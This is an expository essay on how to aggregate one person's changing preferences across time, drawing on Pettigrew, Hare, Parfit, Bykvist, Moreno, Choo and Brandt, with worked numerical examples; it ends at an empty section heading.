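# How to Combine One Person's Conflicting Preferences Across Time

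## The problem of choosing when preferences change

People want different things at different times of life. Someone may care most about adventure at twenty and security at fifty, or move from one end of politics to the other. This hardly matters for small decisions, because the results arrive while the person still has the same preferences. But some decisions take effect only after the person has lost the preferences that led to them. Philosophers discuss these cases in work on rational choice and *prudence*, which means choosing what is best for oneself over one's whole life. It is hard to say which of the person's preferences, past, present or future, should guide such a decision.

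In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) gives the example of Fernando, whose pension scheme lets him make an irreversible choice to have a tenth of his pension payments donated to effective charities once he retires. Fernando now wants to opt in because he thinks it important to give to charities that use money well. But he knows that his values will change by retirement, whatever he does, and that he will then want the money to go to his children. Pettigrew concludes that Fernando should opt in, because he is allowed to give less weight to a later self whose values are very different from his current ones. This conclusion depends on one of several theories, and some of the others imply that he should not opt in.

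### Preferences, utilities and selves

A *preference* is a comparative attitude. Fernando prefers opting in if he ranks it above staying out. A ranking is *ordinal*, which means it gives only the order of the options. A *utility* is a number that represents how strongly someone favours or disfavours an outcome. Utilities are *cardinal*, so they also show how far apart the outcomes are. They have no natural zero or unit, and Pettigrew compares them with temperatures. One rise in temperature can be twice as large as another, but it makes no sense to call a day of 20 degrees Celsius twice as hot as a day of 10, because the ratio is different in Fahrenheit. Similarly, if we multiply all of a person's utilities by the same positive number, or add the same constant to each, they still describe the same attitudes.

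A *self* is a person during a period in which their preferences stay the same. The word implies no theory of personal identity. Fernando today and Fernando in retirement are two selves, but they are the same man with the same pension. An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that takes the preferences of a person's selves and returns one ranking of the options.

Fernando's choice can depend on the rule he uses to combine his preferences. Suppose, for illustration, that today he gives opting in a utility of 8 and staying out a utility of 6, but in retirement he will give them 2 and 9. He opts in if only today's self counts and stays out if only his retired self counts. A vote between the two selves is a tie. If he adds the utilities, which is the simplest method similar to the weighted averages that Pettigrew favours, staying out wins by 15 to 10, provided that the two selves' utilities are on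 a common scale.

One objection is that Fernando needs no such rule, because his present preferences already include however much he cares about his later wishes. Pettigrew, who credits this objection to the philosopher Sarah Moss, grants that it would succeed if utilities only summarised a person's preferences between acts, but he thinks they are more than that. On his view, people have *local* utilities, which record what they value at a given time and plainly change. An aggregation rule specifies how these should affect the utilities a person should use when deciding, which are distinct from the local ones.

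### When a preference is held, and what it is about

Every preference has a time at which someone holds it and a time it concerns. The moral philosopher R. M. Hare based his terms for preferences on this distinction in *Moral Thinking* (1981), and Rønnow-Rasmussen's study of Hare, *Logic Fact and representation*, explains them with the example of a smoker. The smoker wants a cigarette now, which is a *now-for-now* preference. The smoker also wants, now, to have the willpower to refuse the next cigarette in an hour, which is a *now-for-then* preference. But in an hour the smoker will want that cigarette after all, which is a *then-for-then* preference.

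The "then" in a now-for-then preference can also be in the past, or outside the person's life. In *Prudence*, Bricker (1980) mentions a man who wishes he had been in California on a past date when he was in New Jersey, and another who would like his ashes sent to the moon.

Fernando has a now-for-then preference about his pension money and expects to have an opposing then-for-then preference. Hare's "requirement of prudence" favours the then-for-then preference. The diagonal rule does much the same, because it counts only the attitudes people hold while living through a period towards that period's value.

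### How preferences change

In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) sorts preference changes by whether they are gradual or abrupt, how long they last and what causes them. How a change is connected with the decision matters most for choosing an aggregation rule.

Fernando's preferences will change whichever box he ticks. Some people's politics will likewise move slowly from left to right whatever they choose, a change the playwright Alan Bennett called a "dreary safari". In these cases the same selves will exist whatever the person does, so the only question is how to combine their preferences.

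In other cases the decision itself causes the change. A person who values evenings with friends and volunteering above family life may adopt a child and come to value time with the child more. Choosing a career or a marriage partner can have a similar effect. This is a problem for any instruction to "do what will best satisfy your preferences" because, as Bricker points out, people partly create those preferences by acting as they do. To follow it, they would have to compare different sets of preferences, each belonging to a different possible future, as well as degrees of satisfaction.

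Some preferences also reverse repeatedly. Pettigrew describes someone who, at one o'clock, would most like to spend five minutes on social media, would next prefer to spend none, and would least like to spend thirty. Once logged on, they most want the thirty minutes. By half past one their original ranking has returned, and they have ended up with the outcome they ranked last at the start and now rank last again. If this happens every day, the preferences *oscillate*, meaning that they switch back and forth predictably between the same states. The patterns can overlap, since in this example logging on sets off each reversal.

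### A change of preference or a change of belief

Not every change of mind is a change of preference in the sense that causes the problem. In the standard theory of rational choice, expected utility theory, the value of an act *a* is

V(*a*) = Σ P(*s*, supposing *a*) × U(*a* and *s*),

where *s* runs over the possible states of the world, P is the person's degree of belief in each state on the supposition that they do *a*, and U is the utility of doing *a* in that state. A person's ranking of two acts can therefore reverse because P has changed or because U has.

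Suppose that Fernando gives a utility of 10 to a donation that does good and 0 to one that the charity wastes, and that he is 80 per cent confident in the charity. Opting in is then worth 8 to him, against 6 for leaving the money to his children. If a scandal reduces his confidence to 50 per cent, opting in is worth only 5 and he changes his mind, although his utilities haven't changed. Today's Fernando would accept that later decision because he would want it to follow the better evidence. Now suppose instead that his confidence stays at 80 per cent, but the utility of a successful donation falls to 2.5 and that of leaving the money to his children rises to 9. Opting in is then worth 2, which gives the retirement figures used earlier, 2 and 9. In this case, the two selves can disagree about the money even if they agree on every fact about the charity.

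In an intermediate kind of case, a person's want stays constant but the thing that satisfies it changes. Someone who prefers ten pounds to ten dollars on Monday, but the dollars on Friday because the exchange rate has moved, has wanted purchasing power all along. Similarly, Pettigrew holds that someone who enjoys lemon sorbet early in the week and dark chocolate ice cream late in the week wants a pleasant taste throughout, so on Monday they should order chocolate for Friday. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker tried to explain apparent changes of taste in general this way. Pettigrew accepts the explanation for ice cream but doubts that it covers deeper changes, because it is hard to name one thing that a person wanted both before and after becoming a parent. The same doubt applies to Fernando. One could say that he always wants "whatever he then prefers", but that leaves open how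 much his present wishes about the future should count.

A later preference isn't always better informed than an earlier one. *Logic Fact and representation* reports an argument by Ingmar Persson that people's preferences may change because their grasp of the facts has narrowed. Persson thinks it would be imprudent for people who foresee such a change to give way to the later preference, and this seems right. If Fernando expected to turn against charity only because he would have forgotten what it does, he would have little reason to defer to his retired self.

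### Why the obvious answers need a defence

If Fernando does what he wants now, as people usually do, he is using "follow the present preference" as an aggregation rule. This rule gives all the *weight*, or share of influence, to the self who is choosing. If the form had arrived just before he retired, the same rule would have led him to decline. Anyone who defends the rule has to explain why the date of the decision should determine the choice when another self will live with the result.

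Following the final preference gives everything to the last self, however briefly that self exists, though the rule may look wiser because the last self has seen the most. When preferences oscillate, which one comes last is an accident. Bricker describes a man who sets himself goals in youth, attains them all, and looks back on them with disgust in old age. His life was a success by his early standards but a waste by his later ones. Bricker argues that neither view is acceptable alone. The life would have gone better if the man had satisfied both selves, perhaps by becoming someone who could still accept his early goals, and worse if he had satisfied neither. A theory of prudence must therefore merge the rankings into a single "timeless" one, which may not match his preferences at any particular time.

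The most developed defence of giving priority to the present is the *present-aim theory*, which Parfit (1984) describes in three versions in *Reasons and Persons*. On the instrumental version, people have most reason to do whatever would best fulfil their present desires, leaving aside desires for mere means and giving more weight to stronger desires. The deliberative version instead uses the desires they would have when acting if they knew the relevant facts and were thinking clearly. On the critical version, some desires can be criticised in themselves and others may be rationally required. Parfit imagines a man who cares about his pains in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. The man would choose a painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday, although he knows exactly how much it will hurt. On the critical version, which Parfit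 accepts, his indifference is irrational. On the instrumental version, Fernando should opt in if that best fulfils his present desires taken together, but on the critical version one can still ask whether he ought to care more than he does about what he will want in retirement.

Parfit's main target is the *self-interest theory*, on which each person has most reason to do whatever would be best for himself. Parfit (1984), in *Rationality and Time*, notes that many people reject the theory when self-interest conflicts with morality, but most of them keep its demand for equal concern about all parts of one's future. They agree that one should not postpone a pain if that would make it much worse. Henry Sidgwick thought equal concern for all parts of one's conscious life was a prominent element in the common idea of pursuing pleasure rationally, but the chapter *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias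 Toward the Future* replies that most of us have robust preferences that conflict with it. Parfit's own objection, in *Part two* of *Reasons and Persons*, is that the theory is unstable. Self-interest theorists hold that the difference between people is supremely important but the difference between times is not. Moralists can ask why the difference between people should matter so much, and present-aim theorists can ask why the difference between times should matter so little. The theory also does not settle Fernando's case. It requires that his retirement count as fully as any other period, but whether the donation would be worse for him depends on how far getting what he wants is good for him, and on which of his wants count.

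Thomas Nagel, in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), argued from the nature of reasons that all times should be treated alike. If someone will be travelling in Italy next year, they will have a reason to speak Italian then. As Piper's chapter *Nagel's Internalism* explains, this already gives them a reason to enrol in a beginners' course, whether or not they feel any desire to study today. People who recognised only the reasons supplied by their present desires could have reason to start something that they foresee having reason to prevent. Nagel concluded that reasons must be timeless, and that to see oneself as a person who lasts through time is to see the present as one time among others. He also asked about someone who now wants to become a policeman at thirty-five, for no reason to do with the future, and does not expect the desire to last. It is hard to believe that this desire alone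 gives him a reason to prepare. Nagel's argument is strong against ignoring the future, but it is less help where the selves disagree about what is worth doing. If Fernando's concern for charity and his later concern for his children both supply timeless reasons, he still has to weigh one against the other.

### Three questions a rule may answer

An aggregation rule may answer the question of what is good for the person, as Bricker's theory does. He defines the prudent act as the one that would in fact turn out best by the person's own standards, even if nobody could have known it at the time. He leaves aside whether it is rational to be prudent.

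Pettigrew asks what it is rational for a person to choose, given what they believe when they decide. The rational choice can differ from the one that turns out best for the person. Fernando, for example, might rationally give up something that would have been good for him because he cares about things besides his own good, or he might choose sensibly and be unlucky.

Changing preferences also raise a question for anyone who helps or governs another person. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), Pettigrew separates the individual's problem from the problem of when governments may intervene in people's lives. Between two people, the question is hardest when one has made the other a promise. Pettigrew retells Parfit's story of Pyotr, a young Russian socialist who will inherit land and signs a document that will give it to the peasants. Pyotr fears that he will lose his ideals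 with age, so he asks his wife, Anna, to promise that she will refuse if he ever asks her to void the document. Years later he asks. Parfit thinks Anna should refuse, which is puzzling because the person who receives a promise can normally release the one who made it. His explanation is that the older Pyotr is, in an ethically important sense, not the man she made the promise to. Fernando's choice resembles Pyotr's decision to sign, but Fernando has made no promise to anyone. A reader can therefore agree with Parfit about Anna and still doubt that Fernando should bind himself.

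## Counting only what a person wants for the present moment

One way to settle Fernando's case is to leave out what he now wants for his retirement. Each self's preferences then count only for the period in which that self exists. Since the pension money arrives in retirement, his present preference for the charity doesn't count, and the retired Fernando's wish to give the money to his children wins by 9 to 2.

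### Hare's requirement of prudence

Hare proposed this rule in *Moral Thinking* as a requirement on what a prudent person wants. As Rønnow-Rasmussen quotes it, people should always have an overriding preference that the satisfaction of their now-for-now and then-for-then preferences be maximised. This overriding preference is partly about the future, but its only aim for the future is that people's later selves get as much as possible of what they will want then. Under this rule, anyone who satisfies a now-for-then preference at the expense of a then-for-then preference is being imprudent.

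Hare called his requirement a "simplifying assumption" and did not argue that now-for-then preferences are worthless. The assumption let him avoid Richard Brandt's question of whether a preference counts for more if a person holds it for longer. It also suited his larger argument. As Rabinowicz (2009) explains in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, Hare wanted to turn moral conflicts between people into conflicts within one person. For example, a driver who wants to move a stranger's bicycle to make room for a car should imagine being the cyclist. The driver will thereby acquire a preference against moving the bicycle that is as strong as the cyclist's, and can then weigh the two preferences as if both the car and the bicycle were their own. This method requires people to know how to balance their own preferences, which is harder when those preferences conflict across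 time.

As a claim about prudence, the requirement needs more support. In *External and Now-For-Then Preferences in Hare's Theory*, Hajdin (1990) notes that it can easily look ad hoc. Hajdin suggests arguing instead that genuine now-for-then preferences are badly formed and very rare, and that most apparent ones are misleading expressions of something else. That might fit a smoker who really wants to feel in control today, but it fits Fernando less well, because his wish is about where the money will go in retirement. Hare said more than once that his theory could do without the requirement.

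Persson also objects that a later preference may rest on a poorer grasp of the facts. Hare could answer that such a preference does not count because it is irrational, which by his standard means that it would not survive exposure to facts and logic. But Rønnow-Rasmussen points out that the result of this test can vary with the person's character, so a preference that today's self would give up might survive in the later self. Under Hare's requirement, people would then have to give way to a preference they now believe is confused.

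### Getting what one wants when one wants it

Some theories of well-being contain a similar rule. *Desire satisfactionism* is the view that people benefit if and only if they get what they desire. On most versions, they can get it without knowing. People can desire something at one time and get it at another, so defenders of the view have to say when the benefit occurs. According to Chris Heathwood's *concurrentism*, people benefit only at times when they desire something and it is also the case. Concurrentism is about what is good for people, whereas Hare's requirement is about what they should want. But it too leaves out Fernando's wish, because he will have lost it by the time the charity gets the money.

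Forrester (2023), in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, defends concurrentism with a case in which a person has what she desires only when she doesn't desire it. To add some detail, suppose a woman longs for the country only while she lives in the city, and for the city only while she lives in the country. If getting what she desires at any time were enough, she would benefit from both desires. But she never has what she wants while she wants it, and Forrester concludes that she does not benefit at all.

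Forrester also argues from the strength of desires. If a person benefits from a desire at all, the natural measure of the benefit at a time *t* is

B(*t*) = S(*t*),

where S is the strength of the desire at *t*. Once the desire has gone, S(*t*) is zero, and so is the benefit. This excludes benefits that arrive after a person has stopped caring. It does not exclude benefits at a time when the person has the desire but not yet its object, so for those Forrester has to rely on cases like that of the woman who moves. The formula also ignores how long a person has had a desire, and Mariqueo-Russell argues in *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires* that simple concurrentism misvalues fleeting and long-standing desires.

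### Rows, columns and the diagonal

It is easier to compare these views if we set out a life as a grid. In the version that Bykvist (2022) uses in *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time*, each row gives the attitudes of one self and each column stands for a period of life. (A similar grid can compare possible lives instead of periods.) Nagel described a person who prefers their adventurous youth to the quiet old age they expect, but who, once old, prefers the quiet life. Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, gives the case these numbers, in which a plus sign means that the self favours the period and a minus sign that it disfavours it:

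| | Adventurous youth | Quiet old age |
|---|---|---|
| Young self | +10 | −5 |
| Old self | −3 | +7 |

The person lives through both periods, which are equally long. If the two selves' attitudes are on a common scale, there are three ways to work out how good each period is.

| Reading | Youth | Old age | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row | 10 − 5 = 5 | −3 + 7 = 4 | How well the whole life suits the self of that period |
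| Column | 10 − 3 = 7 | −5 + 7 = 2 | How well that period suits both selves |
| Diagonal | 10 | 7 | How well that period suits the self living through it |

All three readings rank youth above old age, but the diagonal gives the whole life a total of 17, while the rows and the columns both give 9 because they contain the same four numbers. The difference of 8 is the two selves' dislike of each other's periods, which the diagonal leaves out.

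### Bykvist's case for the diagonal

Bykvist argues that we should value periods by the diagonal, a view he calls *diagonalism*. On this view, a period is good for people to the degree that they favour it while living through it, and bad to the degree that they disfavour it then. One advantage is that the answer doesn't depend on when we ask. Nagel's person ranks youth higher when young and old age higher when old, but the diagonal values are 10 and 7 at both times. Diagonalism also works when some cells are empty. A child may be too young to imagine adult life, and the adult too old to remember childhood, but each has an attitude to the present.

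Another argument starts from the *resonance constraint*, the idea that something can be good for people only if they care about it. Applied to periods of time, it means that a period can be good for people only if they care about it during that period. This is weaker than diagonalism, although Bykvist takes the two to be the same claim. Someone could accept that a period can be good for people only if they favour it while living through it, and still hold that later regret makes it somewhat less good.

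Bykvist's other cases challenge the rival readings more strongly. In the first case, the earlier self dislikes its own period and looks forward to the next. The later self enjoys its own period but dislikes the past even more than the earlier self did.

| | First period | Second period | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier self | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| Later self | −4 | +4 | 0 |

In the second, the earlier self dislikes both periods and the later self likes both.

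| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier self | −2 | −4 |
| Later self | +2 | +4 |
| Column sum | 0 | 0 |

In both lives the person goes from disliking the present (−2) to liking it (+4), which is plainly an improvement. Only the diagonal shows this improvement in both lives, since the row sums show none in the first and the column sums show none in the second.

The diagonal can rank two periods in the opposite order from both selves. Suppose the earlier self gives the two periods −2 and −4, and the later self gives them +4 and +2. Both selves prefer the first period, but the diagonal counts only the earlier self's −2 for the first period and the later self's +2 for the second, so it ranks the second higher. Bykvist accepts this result because the person disliked the first period while living through it.

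He also shows that deferring to the selves when they agree can produce a circular ranking. Suppose three selves give three periods the values (2, 1, 3), (3, 2, 1) and (1, 3, 2). The first and second selves both prefer the first period to the second, the second and third selves both prefer the second period to the third, and the third and first selves both prefer the third period to the first. If a period is better whenever the two selves concerned prefer it, then the first period is better than the second, the second is better than the third, and the third is better than the first. The diagonal makes all three equally good, because each self gives its own period a value of 2.

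### Moreno's reply

Moreno thinks the row and column sums answer two different questions, both worth asking. Suppose a woman owns a watch and a ring all her life, and her young and old selves value them by the numbers in Nagel's case. The row sum, 5, is how well off she is when young, given what she then thinks of both objects. The column sum, 7, is how good the watch is for her over her life. These questions are easy to tell apart when they concern a watch. But a period of life is both a time at which people have attitudes and something they have attitudes about, so it is easy to confuse the question of when she was better off with the question of which period was better for her.

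Moreno uses this distinction to answer Bykvist's tables. In the first life, the person is equally well off in both periods, but the second period is better for them because the column sum rises from −6 to +6. In the second life, the two periods are equally good for the person, but they are better off in the later one because the row sum rises from −6 to +6. So each life improves in one of the two senses.

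Moreno suggests that readers who still feel something is missing are misreading the numbers. Suppose the woman loses the watch while she is young and gets the ring only when she is old. Her young self's −5 for the ring could mean that she would dislike wearing it now. In that case the dislike is hypothetical, her two selves don't disagree, and only the diagonal matters. Similarly, someone who loves grapes but expects to go off them probably doesn't care whether their older self has any. But the −5 could also mean that the young woman already minds that she will own a ring when she is old. Then she has something to be dissatisfied about now, and Moreno thinks it arbitrary to leave that out when we ask how well off she is.

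This explanation works for grapes, but not for every case. Bykvist describes someone who grows up in adversity, hates it (−1), and wishes for a fulfilling future (+2), which later comes. The wish is real, and the row sum for childhood is +1, which implies that the childhood was good. That is hard to believe, because the good life had not yet begun when the child was suffering. Moreno imagines such a person replying that hope made the early years worth living. That may be true, but the child would have had the same hope if the future had turned out badly. The child benefited from hoping, which took place during childhood, so the diagonal can count it.

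Moreno's point that there are two questions still holds, but one of the illustrations needs a correction. Moreno suggests that when we decide whether to add a period to a life, the column sum for that period is the amount the whole life would gain. In Nagel's case, a life consisting only of youth would be worth 10. Adding old age lowers the total to 9, even though old age has a column sum of +2, because the old self dislikes the youthful period. The column sum gives the right answer only if the added self doesn't care about the other periods.

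### Plans, promises and ideals

If only now-for-now preferences counted towards the value of a whole life, plans would have no value beyond the moments they consist of. Bykvist rejects this. People want to work hard before they receive thanks, and would rather have a relationship that starts badly and ends well than the reverse. He also describes a writer who finishes a masterpiece, hopes to see it published, and falls into a coma before it is. The writer has no attitudes when the book comes out, so counting only now-for-now preferences would give its publication no value. Bykvist thinks publication makes the writer's life better without making any period of it better. On his view, getting what one wanted for another time improves the overall structure of a life, and the benefit either has no date or belongs to the two separate times taken together.

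Bykvist therefore uses the diagonal to value periods, but lets all of a person's attitudes count towards the value of the life. Bykvist doesn't fix the weight of attitudes about other times, but suggests that it may depend on such things as how the attitude arose and how closely the two selves are connected psychologically. To illustrate, if attitudes about the present have weight 1, attitudes about other times have weight *w*, and we simply add, the life in Nagel's case is worth 17 − 8*w*. A placid life, in which the person favours each period by 6 while living through it and has no view about the other, is worth 12. The life in Nagel's case is better than that life if *w* is below 0.625, and worse if *w* is above it.

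Promises to oneself are a harder test, because they are meant to bind a later self who may have changed. Rønnow-Rasmussen's *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences* mentions someone who wants to give money to Oxfam later, even if they have become too selfish to want to by then. This is very close to Fernando's wish. Rønnow-Rasmussen argues that such a preference can be satisfied, since the money only has to go to Oxfam at the right time. So anyone who excludes it has to explain why satisfying it has no value.

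Hare's rule does better with the smoker who resolves to refuse the next cigarette. It gives the resolution itself no weight, but it counts the preferences of the smoker's later selves, who will want to breathe easily, and these may outweigh the craving. If every later self of the donor would rather keep the money, however, the rule implies that the donor should disregard the resolution. Whether or not people can owe anything to a past self, a resolution is meant to have some force even after a person stops wanting to keep it.

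Ideals raise the same difficulty. Bykvist wants to be honest and healthy in the future, even if he will hate honesty and health by then. Choo (2025), in *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, gives the example of a husband who wants to look after his wife when he is old, whether or not he will still want to. A concurrentist can reply that these ideals matter for reasons other than the person's own good, so the husband should care for his wife for her sake, even if it doesn't benefit him. That is a reasonable defence of a theory of well-being, but it is less use to Hare. He asks people to aim above all to satisfy now-for-now and then-for-then preferences, so the husband's ideal cannot prevail over what he will want in old age.

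### When desire and object do not overlap

Concurrentists hold that people gain nothing from a desire whose object comes at another time. Other desire satisfactionists disagree, and Choo compares their answers to the question of when the benefit occurs:

| View | The object comes before the desire | The object comes after the desire has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Time of object | When the object occurs | When the object occurs |
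| Time of desire | While the person has the desire | While the person has the desire |
| Later time | While the person has the desire | When the object occurs |
| Fusion | At both times taken together | At both times taken together |
| Concurrentism | Never | Never |
| Choo's view | While the person has the desire | Never |

Bradley (2016), in *Well-Being at a Time*, objects to most of these views. Suppose that someone alive today hopes that people will reach Mars, and the first crew lands there in 2400. On the time-of-object view, the landing benefits that person centuries after their death. The time-of-desire view implies that a girl who dreams of becoming an astronaut has a better childhood if she succeeds as an adult. On the later-time view, people can benefit from getting something they no longer care about. Bradley thinks concurrentism is the best of the views that philosophers have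 defended. The blog post *Locating the benefit of future-directed desires* (2013) expresses doubt that a benefit needs a date at all, but favors the time of the desire if it does.

Choo's own proposal treats the past and the future differently, based on two cases. At twenty-one, Gary wants to live in Japan one day. Later in his twenties he loses interest, but at thirty his employer sends him there anyway. Choo thinks that Gary doesn't benefit. Helen sang karaoke at university without caring how well she sang. At fifty she takes up singing seriously and wishes she had sung well at university, which in fact she had. Choo thinks that Helen does benefit, at fifty, even if she never finds out. Choo admits that not everyone has both reactions, and it is less obvious that Helen benefits than that Gary doesn't.

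Two principles further support the proposal. Dale Dorsey holds that people benefit at a time only if they have the relevant desire then. Eden Lin holds that they do not benefit until every condition for the benefit has been met. In Gary's case, Dorsey's principle rules out a benefit at thirty and Lin's rules out one at twenty-one, so there is no time at which he benefits. In Helen's case, both principles allow a benefit at fifty. Donald Bruckner, who defends the time-of-desire view, would object that it can already be true at twenty-one that Gary will live in Japan, just as a shot can turn out to have been a killing when the victim dies later. Choo replies that by this reasoning a woman's desire could be satisfied in 1999, before she formed it, if it was already true then that she would form it and get what she wanted.

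Concurrentism is also compatible with both principles, so the choice between it and Choo's view depends on Helen's case and on an argument about distance. Desire satisfactionists agree that a man on Earth is worse off if his wife is unfaithful to him on the moon. Choo asks why distance in time should matter if distance in space doesn't. Bradley answers that people are well or badly off at times, but not at places. Choo responds that whether a benefit has a date is a separate issue from whether distance prevents it. That seems right, but it only removes an objection to the claim that Helen benefits. Someone who doesn't already think she does has little reason to give up concurrentism.

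The choice would affect Nagel's case. If thwarted wishes harm people in the way that fulfilled ones benefit them, then on Choo's view the young self's −5 for old age doesn't count, but the old self's −3 for youth does, and it is subtracted from old age. Youth is then worth 10, and old age falls from 7 to 4. Nothing changes for Fernando, because his present wish about his retirement still has no weight. But a young person deciding how to spend the next ten years would have to consider how they will feel about those years later, which neither concurrentism nor the diagonal requires.

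## Whether abandoned preferences still count

When Fernando retires, his wish to give to charity will be a past preference about the present. The diagonal rule leaves it out because he doesn't hold it at the time it concerns. Many philosophers would leave it out because he no longer has it, since they think people's past preferences should have no weight in their present choices.

### Brandt's thesis

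Richard Brandt thought it would be strange for people to give weight to what they wanted ten years earlier when deciding what to do for themselves. Childhood wishes make this persuasive, and Pettigrew quotes Hare and Parfit describing theirs. As a small boy Hare wanted to drive railway engines, and he imagines being offered the job just as he is about to start a doctorate in Greek literature. Parfit most wanted to be a poet when he was young, and asks whether this gives him a reason to write poems now that he no longer wants to. Brandt's own example is a child who wants to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday. In the version in Kauppinen's *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*, the child is eleven and will dread the ride when the day comes, and it is hard to believe that he should go anyway.

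Brandt used this point against the kind of utilitarianism that aims to satisfy people's desires. An old desire about today can still be satisfied today, so a theory that values satisfaction as such has to count it. The theory then cannot explain why counting it seems strange.

Rønnow-Rasmussen considers three ways utilitarians could treat abandoned preferences and finds a problem with each. They could value only the pleasure of getting what one wants. That would exclude old desires, but it would also exclude a father's wish that his daughters be happy whether or not he ever hears about it. They could instead go by strength alone. Suppose Tom has inherited his parents' house and doesn't mind whether he sells it, while his sister used to be strongly against selling and is now mildly in favour. Because her old preference is stronger, this view implies that Tom should keep the house, although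 nobody wants him to any more. Finally, they could give old desires less weight, but Rønnow-Rasmussen finds no justification for the reduction.

Pettigrew gives the thesis an exact form. Suppose that the utility a person should use in a decision is a weighted sum of the utilities of all their selves,

U = *w*₁U₁ + *w*₂U₂ + … + *w*ₙUₙ,

and that the present self is number *p*. According to the thesis, *w*ᵢ must be 0 whenever *i* is less than *p*. Old preferences may still be evidence of what the person will want later, but they have no other role. This is a very strong claim because it covers every past self in every decision. To refute it, Pettigrew needs only one case in which a person may give an earlier self some weight. Brandt may not have held it so strictly, since he once allowed that it can be plausible not to "ignore past desires altogether". Rønnow-Rasmussen could not find an explanation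 of "altogether" anywhere in his work.

### Three reasons to disregard an old wish

Childhood wishes are poor evidence that abandoned preferences don't count, because their age is often not their only defect. Many are conditional on the person still having them later. A child who wants to ride a roller coaster at fifty probably wants this only if he still likes roller coasters then. If he doesn't, the wish no longer applies and can't be satisfied or frustrated. But Parfit says that his wish to be a poet was not conditional in this way.

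Other wishes rest on ignorance. A small boy who wants to be an engine driver may know almost nothing about the working day. This is a good reason to discount his wish, but it applies equally to present wishes. Similarly, if utilities are estimates of how valuable things really are, people who revise an estimate have normally taken the old one into account already, so giving it more weight would count it twice. Pettigrew thinks this may explain some of the resistance to counting past preferences, but he rejects this view of utilities. Sarch (2013), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Time*, doubts that better information would stop preferences from changing. People's tastes and priorities sometimes change even when they have learned nothing new.

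The thesis therefore depends on a third kind of case, in which someone wanted a thing unconditionally, knew what it involved, and has simply stopped wanting it. If such a wish has no weight, it must be because it is past. Parfit's wish to be a poet is the closest childhood example, and also the one where it is least obvious whether the wish still counts.

### The deathbed case

Brandt credits Parfit and James Griffin with a more serious example. In Pettigrew's version, Bill has been an atheist all his adult life and has valued facing death with dignity and finding meaning in his life without a god. On his deathbed he is terrified, his life seems meaningless, and he wants a priest. Since he has only minutes left, his present and future selves all want the priest. If his past selves have no weight, he should call the priest, and many people find that conclusion hard to accept.

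Brandt suggested that Bill can ignore his new desire because it is not "ideal". Pettigrew replies that Brandt has already told Bill to ignore his old desires, so nothing would be left to guide him. Brandt may have an answer, since Sarch lists him among those who think that what counts is what people would want under ideal conditions. He could say that Bill should do what he would want now if he were calm and thinking clearly, which might well be to die without a priest. But this answer would fail if Bill's new desire survived calm reflection, and Sarch sees no reason why it could not.

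Pettigrew thinks that Bill's values have probably not changed and that he is instead being tempted. Economists often treat temptation as a brief change of preference, but Pettigrew objects that this leaves out the struggle, since people who simply switched preferences and acted on the new ones would feel no conflict. He thinks that people who give in to temptation keep their values, but something interferes with the usual connection between those values and their actions. Anxiety can have a similar effect on beliefs. Someone who knows that a plane crash is extremely unlikely may still make a long journey by land, as if a crash were likely. If terror is affecting Bill in this way, calling the priest would go against his current values, so there is no need to appeal to those of his past selves.

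To support this reading, Pettigrew describes Brenda, an atheist who sees Michelangelo's *Pietà* on a trip to the Vatican. She is deeply moved, returns to it every day, and becomes a believer. She is fatally injured in a car accident on the way home and asks for a priest. Few people would object to calling one, although she has been an atheist for almost as long as Bill. The difference seems to be that she has really changed.

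So the deathbed case does not refute Brandt's thesis, but Pettigrew's answer works only if Bill is still an atheist at heart. If we stipulate that he isn't, we should treat Bill like Brenda. Sarch holds instead that desires about other times can affect how much welfare a life contains, even if the person later loses them. A visit from the priest could then make Bill's life worse overall. Sarch suggests that this seems wrong to us because we experience our present selves much more vividly than our past ones. We naturally care more about what is good for us now, but acting on that concern may not make our lives as a whole go best. Sarch's account may explain why Bill would want the priest, but it gives him little reason to send the priest away.

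### The Beneficiary Principle

Pettigrew looks for a better counterexample in what people owe to each other. Roshni's grandmother worked long hours at manual jobs to put Roshni's mother through school. Later, the grandmother gave up much of the time she would have spent painting and walking in the countryside to teach Roshni poetry, music and mathematics. Her grandmother has just died, and Roshni is deciding whether to go to university. She leans slightly against it. She knows her grandmother wanted her to go, although her grandmother never said so.

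If Roshni let that wish tip the balance, nobody would tell her it was a mistake to count a past wish. Pettigrew thinks her choice rests on two reasonable ideas. She wants to do something good for a person who made sacrifices for her, and she believes she can benefit the dead by doing what they wanted. Pettigrew defends the second, more controversial idea by saying that to benefit people is to bring the world closer to what they permissibly value, which doesn't require any change in them. For example, we can benefit a friend by giving to their favourite charity, even if they never find out.

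Pettigrew then turns to Blandine, who for years wanted above all to explore human emotion through music. She practised her instruments when she could have been with her friends. She also worked hard at school, knowing that musicians rarely earn much and that she would need another way to support herself. Two weeks ago her values changed, and she now cares most about particle physics. On the same day, some friends ask her to join a band and a university offers her a place to study physics. She owes the university place to the work of past selves who wanted to be musicians. Pettigrew concludes that she may give their preferences some weight, just as Roshni may with her grandmother's, and if he is right, Brandt's thesis is false.

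Pettigrew also argues for a stronger claim, the *Beneficiary Principle*. Applied to a single person, it obliges a self that has justly benefited from certain sacrifices by earlier selves to give those selves' preferences some weight. He bases this on a principle about different people, which resembles H. L. A. Hart's and John Rawls's explanations of why those who benefit from a cooperative scheme should do their share. But Pettigrew's principle requires beneficiaries to take account of what the people who sacrificed wanted, which need not be a similar sacrifice in return. For instance, if taxpayers don't want the poorest residents to pay tax, the principle doesn't require those residents to pay it.

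Robert Nozick objected to Rawls that people cannot throw books into your house and then demand payment for them. Pettigrew replies that an obligation can be real even if nobody may enforce it. He also imagines a group of people, perhaps held by a kidnapper, who take turns making all the group's decisions. Whoever has the power ought to consider what the others want. A person's successive selves are in a similar position, but the case supports a different principle from the one Pettigrew is defending, because the obligation comes from having all the power and would exist even if nobody had made any sacrifices.

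### What counts as a sacrifice

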